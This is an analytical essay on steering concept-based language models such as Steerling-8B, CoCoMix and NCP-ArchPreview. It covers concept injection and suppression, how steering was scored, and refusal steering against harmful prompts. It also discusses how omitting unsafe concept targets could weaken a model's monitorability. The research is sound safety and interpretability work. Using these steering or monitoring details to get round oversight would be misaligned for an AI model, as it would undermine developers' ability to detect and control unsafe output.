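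This kind of edit doesn't depend on the concept module recognizing the concept, because whatever the recognized concepts don't account for goes into the residual and still reaches the output layer. An ordinary transformer would respond to such an addition too, and Guide Labs acknowledges that adding directions to hidden states is a well-established way to steer trained models. In the company's view, Steerling-8B's advantage is that the direction is one of the model's parameters, whereas researchers have to estimate a direction from an ordinary model's hidden states.

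### Suppressing a concept without promoting unrelated words

Subtracting a concept's vector lowers the logits of tokens that line up with it but raises the logits of tokens that point the other way. When Guide Labs subtracted the concept of academic and commercial publishing, tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoints" rose. To prevent this, the company combines a negative injection with a correction to the logits that can only lower them:

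$$\ell_y \leftarrow \ell_y-s\,\text{ReLU}(e_c^\top W_y)$$

The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero. If the concept's direction gives "Publisher" a score of 4 and "breakpoints" a score of −3, plain subtraction with $s = 1$ changes their logits by −4 and +3. With the ReLU, the changes are −4 and 0.

The correction is built from the concept's vector and doesn't include its activation, so it lowers the same tokens by the same amount whether or not the passage is about the concept. For example, suppressing landlord–tenant law might also make "lease" less likely in a passage about cars. Setting the activation to zero in the final module is more selective, because it changes nothing where the concept was inactive.

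### Steerling-8B's steering scores

*Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) tests 100 concepts with 20 prompts each, for 2,000 outputs in total. A 24-billion-parameter Mistral model scores each output for text quality and for how strongly it expresses the concept. Guide Labs' technical report uses a similar test with 72 randomly chosen concepts, a fixed prompt and 128-token passages, and scores both measures from 0 to 2. It also includes a prompting baseline, which puts the concept's label and description before the text.

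| Test | Condition | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| February, 100 concepts | Unedited | 0.015 | 1.633 | 0.029 |
| | Steered | 0.783 | 1.371 | 0.997 |
| After pretraining, 72 concepts | Unedited | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| | Prompted | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| | Steered | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| After mid-training | Steered | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

The harmonic mean is low if either score is low, so a model can't score well just by writing fluent text on the wrong subject or repeating the right keywords. Scores from the two tests aren't comparable, since even the unedited model's quality differs greatly between them.

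Steering clearly adds the concept, but the average score doesn't show how many outputs succeed. The judge's instructions define a concept score of 1 as weak or indirect evidence of the concept and 2 as strong evidence. An average of 1.247 could mean that most outputs show weak evidence, or that about 62% show strong evidence and the rest show none.

Averaging the concept and quality scores across outputs before taking their harmonic mean can also inflate the result. If half the outputs scored 2 for concept and 0 for quality, and the other half scored the reverse, both averages would be 1 and so would their harmonic mean, even though every output had failed on one measure. Guide Labs also calculates the harmonic mean for each output before averaging, which lowers the final model's score from 1.148 to 0.963.

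After pretraining, prompting had a better harmonic mean than steering because the prompted text was much more fluent. Prompting improved quality over the unedited model, perhaps because a stated subject makes a coherent passage easier to write. Steering lowered quality by only 12%. It also scored higher on concept presence (1.072 versus 0.908 for prompting), which makes it the better choice for applications that need a concept to be as strongly present as possible.

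The mid-trained model's steering score of 1.148 is about the same as the earlier prompting score of 1.156, but the report has no prompting score for the mid-trained model. Mid-training made the whole model better and may have improved prompting too. Steerling-8B was also not trained to follow instructions, and prompting would probably work better on a model that was.

Nguyen argues that prompting has other weaknesses, since a hostile user can override a system prompt and a successful prompt doesn't reveal which part of the model produced the result. Users can't change an edit to the hidden states, though they could still write text that pushes the model in the opposite direction. The February test doesn't include hostile prompts, so it doesn't measure the size of this advantage.

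The judge appears to be the same Mistral model that wrote the concept labels. If it makes the same error about a concept when labeling and scoring, it could give high scores to text that a person would consider off-topic.

### Training the model to respond to edits

After pretraining, the activations of about a third of the concepts stayed near zero in the concept module throughout the generated passage, at every injection strength. Guide Labs attributes this to training, which had not included injected vectors.

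The company added four short steering phases near the start of mid-training. In these phases, the data marks which individual tokens express a concept, and training injects the concept's vector at those positions, written $\mathcal{I}$ here. Two additional losses reward the model for responding:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{respond}}=-\frac{1}{|\mathcal{I}|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal{I}}\log k_{c,t}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{express}}=-\frac{1}{|\mathcal{I}|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal{I}}\log\sum_{y\in T_c}p_t(y)$$

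The first loss falls as the injected concept's activation approaches 1. The second falls as the model gives more probability to $T_c$, a set of tokens unusually common in text about the concept. If the activation is 0.5 and the set's total probability is 0.2, the losses are 0.69 and 1.61. Training also keeps the ordinary token loss so that the text stays coherent.

Comparing two 10-billion-token runs isolates the effect of these phases. Without them, steering scored 1.208 for concept and 0.989 for quality. With them, it scored 1.244 and 1.139, so most of the improvement was in fluency. A single injection at a strength of 1 was also enough to activate the target concept in the run with these phases. Mid-training without any steering phases had already raised the concept score from 1.072 to 1.208.

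Learning to respond to edits hardly changed the model's general abilities. MMLU went from 37.0% to 38.4% and GSM8K from 43.1% to 41.5%. Both scores were measured without an edit, so they don't show whether the model can still solve mathematics problems while someone is steering it.

The final model, after 150 billion tokens of mid-training, had a lower steering quality (1.064) than the 10-billion-token run with steering phases (1.139). The two runs used different data, so the reason is uncertain. The model may have partly unlearned its response to edits during the long stretch of ordinary training after the steering phases.

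### Editing several concepts at once

Guide Labs calls the combination of several edits "concept algebra". One of Nguyen's examples is a health assistant that has to give medical guidance and also consider the legal consequences of its advice. To steer towards two concepts, the company adds their vectors and scales the sum to length 1:

$$e_{ab}=\frac{K_a+K_b}{\lVert K_a+K_b\rVert_2}$$

This can give the two concepts unequal weight. If $K_a$ is (3, 0) and $K_b$ is (0, 1), the combined direction is (0.95, 0.32), so the first concept gets three times the strength of the second. Scaling each vector to length 1 before adding them would give both the same weight.

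At the last layer, the effects of two edits on the logits add up exactly. The effects of injections at earlier layers aren't guaranteed to, because later layers aren't linear. Nguyen criticizes methods that steer ordinary models for lacking this guarantee, but the injection method for Steerling-8B lacks it too. He demonstrates combined edits in his post but doesn't score them, so it is unclear how often both concepts appear in the output or how much the edits reduce fluency.

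### Reducing harmful output without retraining

Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) uses concept edits to reduce harmful responses. The company measured how often the model responded harmfully to prompts from WildGuard, a dataset that includes requests for dangerous or manipulative content. Editing concepts reduced the rate from 80% to 29% without changing any weights.

The post describes two kinds of edit. The first is to find the concepts active during a harmful response and suppress them. The second is to record the activations that go with a refusal, such as "I cannot help with that", and impose them when the model responds to a harmful prompt.

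The reduction is large, but it's hard to interpret without results on harmless prompts. A model that refused every request would have a harmful response rate of 0% but be useless. Imposing the activations of a refusal could also make the model refuse harmless questions, so the method needs a reliable way to decide when to use it. The post doesn't report how often the edited model refuses harmless requests or how the edits affect unrelated abilities. Guide Labs acknowledges that it concentrated on safety applications rather than broader capabilities, and that it has only begun to stress-test the method.

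The company also reports that the edits did better than fine-tuning on 10,000 corrective examples. But the fine-tuned model was LLaMA-8B, so the comparison mixes the effect of the method with differences between the models. Fine-tuning Steerling-8B on the same examples would be a fairer test, as would adding a refusal instruction to the prompt. A base model that responds harmfully to 80% of such prompts also leaves more room for improvement than a model that has already learned to refuse.

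### How ordinary models compare

Ordinary models can also be steered, sometimes with very simple methods. One is to average the hidden states for texts that contain a concept, subtract the average for texts that don't, and add the difference, called the steering direction, to the model's hidden states as it writes. This requires some labelled examples but no SAE or special pretraining.

*AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering methods, found that prompting and other simple baselines outperform SAE features. Its data includes model-written answers to the same kinds of instruction, with and without a chosen concept. A later paper, *Steering LLMs?* (2026), disputes the general conclusion. It reports that SAEs can outperform simple baselines on AxBench's ratings, using labels from several Stack Exchange forums and two layers of Gemma-2-9b-it, an instruction-tuned Google model. The disagreement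 suggests that the ranking depends on the concepts, the layer and how researchers match features to concepts, so neither result settles how well SAE features steer in general.

*Steering LLMs?* also presents its examples more carefully than the CoCoMix preprint. It shows a random selection, with strengths chosen to give a visible effect whether or not that effect matched the label, and all the generated texts are public.

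AxBench's result doesn't directly apply to CoCoMix. AxBench uses SAE features to steer a finished model that wasn't trained to take them as input, whereas CoCoMix trains its later layers to use a vector built from predicted features. Steerling-8B's scores can't be compared with AxBench's either, even though Guide Labs follows AxBench's evaluation protocol, because AxBench gives instructions to instruction-following models and Steerling-8B only continues a text.

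To show that concept training makes a model easier to steer, researchers would need to train two models of the same size on the same data, one with concept targets and one without. They would steer the first through its concepts and the second with prompts, averaged directions and SAE features, then compare how much each method reduces output quality at the same concept score. Neither the CoCoMix preprint nor the Steerling-8B report makes this comparison. Tack and colleagues compare their 386-million-parameter model with a GPT-2 less than a third of its size. Guide Labs trained pairs of small models with and without the concept module, which would be a good starting point, but the report compares them on loss and not on steering.

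### What a strong edit can't show

An edit can have a large effect even if the concept hardly matters in normal use. Suppose a model is choosing between "cancelled" and "delayed", with equal logits, and the concept "severe weather" contributes 0.1 to the logit of "cancelled". Removing the concept lowers the probability of "cancelled" from 50% to 47.5%. Multiplying its contribution by 10 instead raises the probability to 71%. Removing the concept is a better measure of its normal role, although amplifying it has a larger effect.

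Steerling-8B's calibration makes this problem worse. It sets the strength of each injection so that the direct effect on at least one token reaches the same target. A concept that adds almost nothing to any ordinary prediction is therefore injected more strongly. This is sensible for controlling a model, but it makes successful steering weak evidence of how the model reaches its decisions when nobody intervenes.

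Removing a concept at its natural strength is more informative, though it can fail to show that the model uses the concept. If the hidden state also represents the storm in another form, the model might still write "cancelled" after the edit, even though it would normally have used the concept. This could happen in CoCoMix or Steerling-8B, since both let information bypass the concepts. A strong edit is good evidence that a concept can affect the output, but to find out whether it normally does, researchers would have to remove it across a large sample of ordinary text and measure how the predictions change.

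### Retraining a codebook as a coarser edit

In NCP-ArchPreview, a user could edit a predicted concept directly by raising the weight of one codebook entry, which would move the predicted vector for the next four tokens towards that entry. But nobody has named the entries, so the user wouldn't know which one to raise. The *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* instead changes the model's behaviour by retraining all the codebooks and their prediction heads on text about one subject, keeping the rest of the model fixed.

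The table adds retraining the whole model and results on general tests to the earlier comparison with LoRA. The first number in each cell is the gain in percentage points on the target subject, and the second is the change in the average score on five general tests.

| Subject | Codebooks and heads | LoRA | Whole model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Code | +2.65 / −0.42 | +1.34 / −0.11 | −1.61 / −0.48 |
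| Mathematics | +4.27 / +0.39 | +3.15 / −0.42 | +6.16 / −0.97 |
| Knowledge (TriviaQA) | +9.19 / +0.03 | +17.48 / −0.14 | +18.00 / −0.29 |

Retraining the codebooks works best for mathematics, where it beats LoRA on both the target and the general tests. It does much worse than LoRA on knowledge. The report suggests that a transformer stores many of its facts in layers that stay fixed during this retraining, so new codebooks can't change those facts directly.

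The codebook version's lead on code depends on one test, MBPP+, where it gained 1.59 points while LoRA lost 7.67 and the fully retrained model lost 22.49. On the other three code tests, the codebook version gained an average of 3.0 points, compared with 4.3 for LoRA and 5.4 for the fully retrained model. MBPP+ applies stricter checks to many of the same problems as MBPP, on which all three methods improved. The large drops may therefore reflect the form of the answers more than programming ability, but avoiding them is still useful.

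Retraining the codebooks is also faster and uses less memory. It processed 15,632 tokens per second on each processor, compared with 10,400 for LoRA and 7,739 for retraining the whole model, and used 32% of the available memory, compared with 49% and 90%. At two bytes per parameter, a retrained set of 17 million parameters would take up about 34 megabytes, so a developer could store one for each subject and swap them as needed. LoRA's added matrices are equally small and can be swapped the same way.

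Retraining is a much less precise form of control than steering. It requires training data, affects everything the model writes, and changes thousands of codebook entries at once. If the retrained model becomes better at algebra, a person can't tell from the codebooks which concept changed.

### Leaving unsafe concepts out of the targets

Tack and colleagues suggest leaving unsafe features out of CoCoMix's targets, which amounts to an edit made before training. They present this as future work and don't test it in the preprint.

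Leaving one feature out of CoCoMix's concept targets probably wouldn't remove much of what the model learns about it, because the model would still learn about that feature roughly as an ordinary language model does. Ordinary models have no concept targets and still learn dangerous material from their training text.

The omission could also make the model harder to monitor. At every position, the concept loss lowers the logits of features that aren't among the labels. If a feature never appears as a label, training would lower its logit everywhere, including in passages where the feature applies. The model might still write about the unsafe topic, but its concept predictions would no longer show this, and raising or lowering that logit might no longer have a useful effect.

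It may be better to keep the unsafe feature as a target and set its column in the compression matrix to zero. The concept head would still learn to recognize the topic, so a developer could use the feature's logit as a warning, but the feature would contribute nothing directly to the inserted vector. This wouldn't remove the knowledge, because the upper layers also receive the hidden states. Removing the dangerous text from the training data addresses the source more directly, but may leave the model less able to recognize a dangerous request.

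Testing the proposal would require training at least three models on the same text: one with all the concept targets, one without the unsafe ones, and an ordinary model with none. Researchers could then compare how often each model writes harmful material, and train probes on the hidden states to check whether the omitted concepts are still there. They should also fine-tune each model briefly on harmful examples to see whether those concepts return within a few training steps, which would show that the model still had them.
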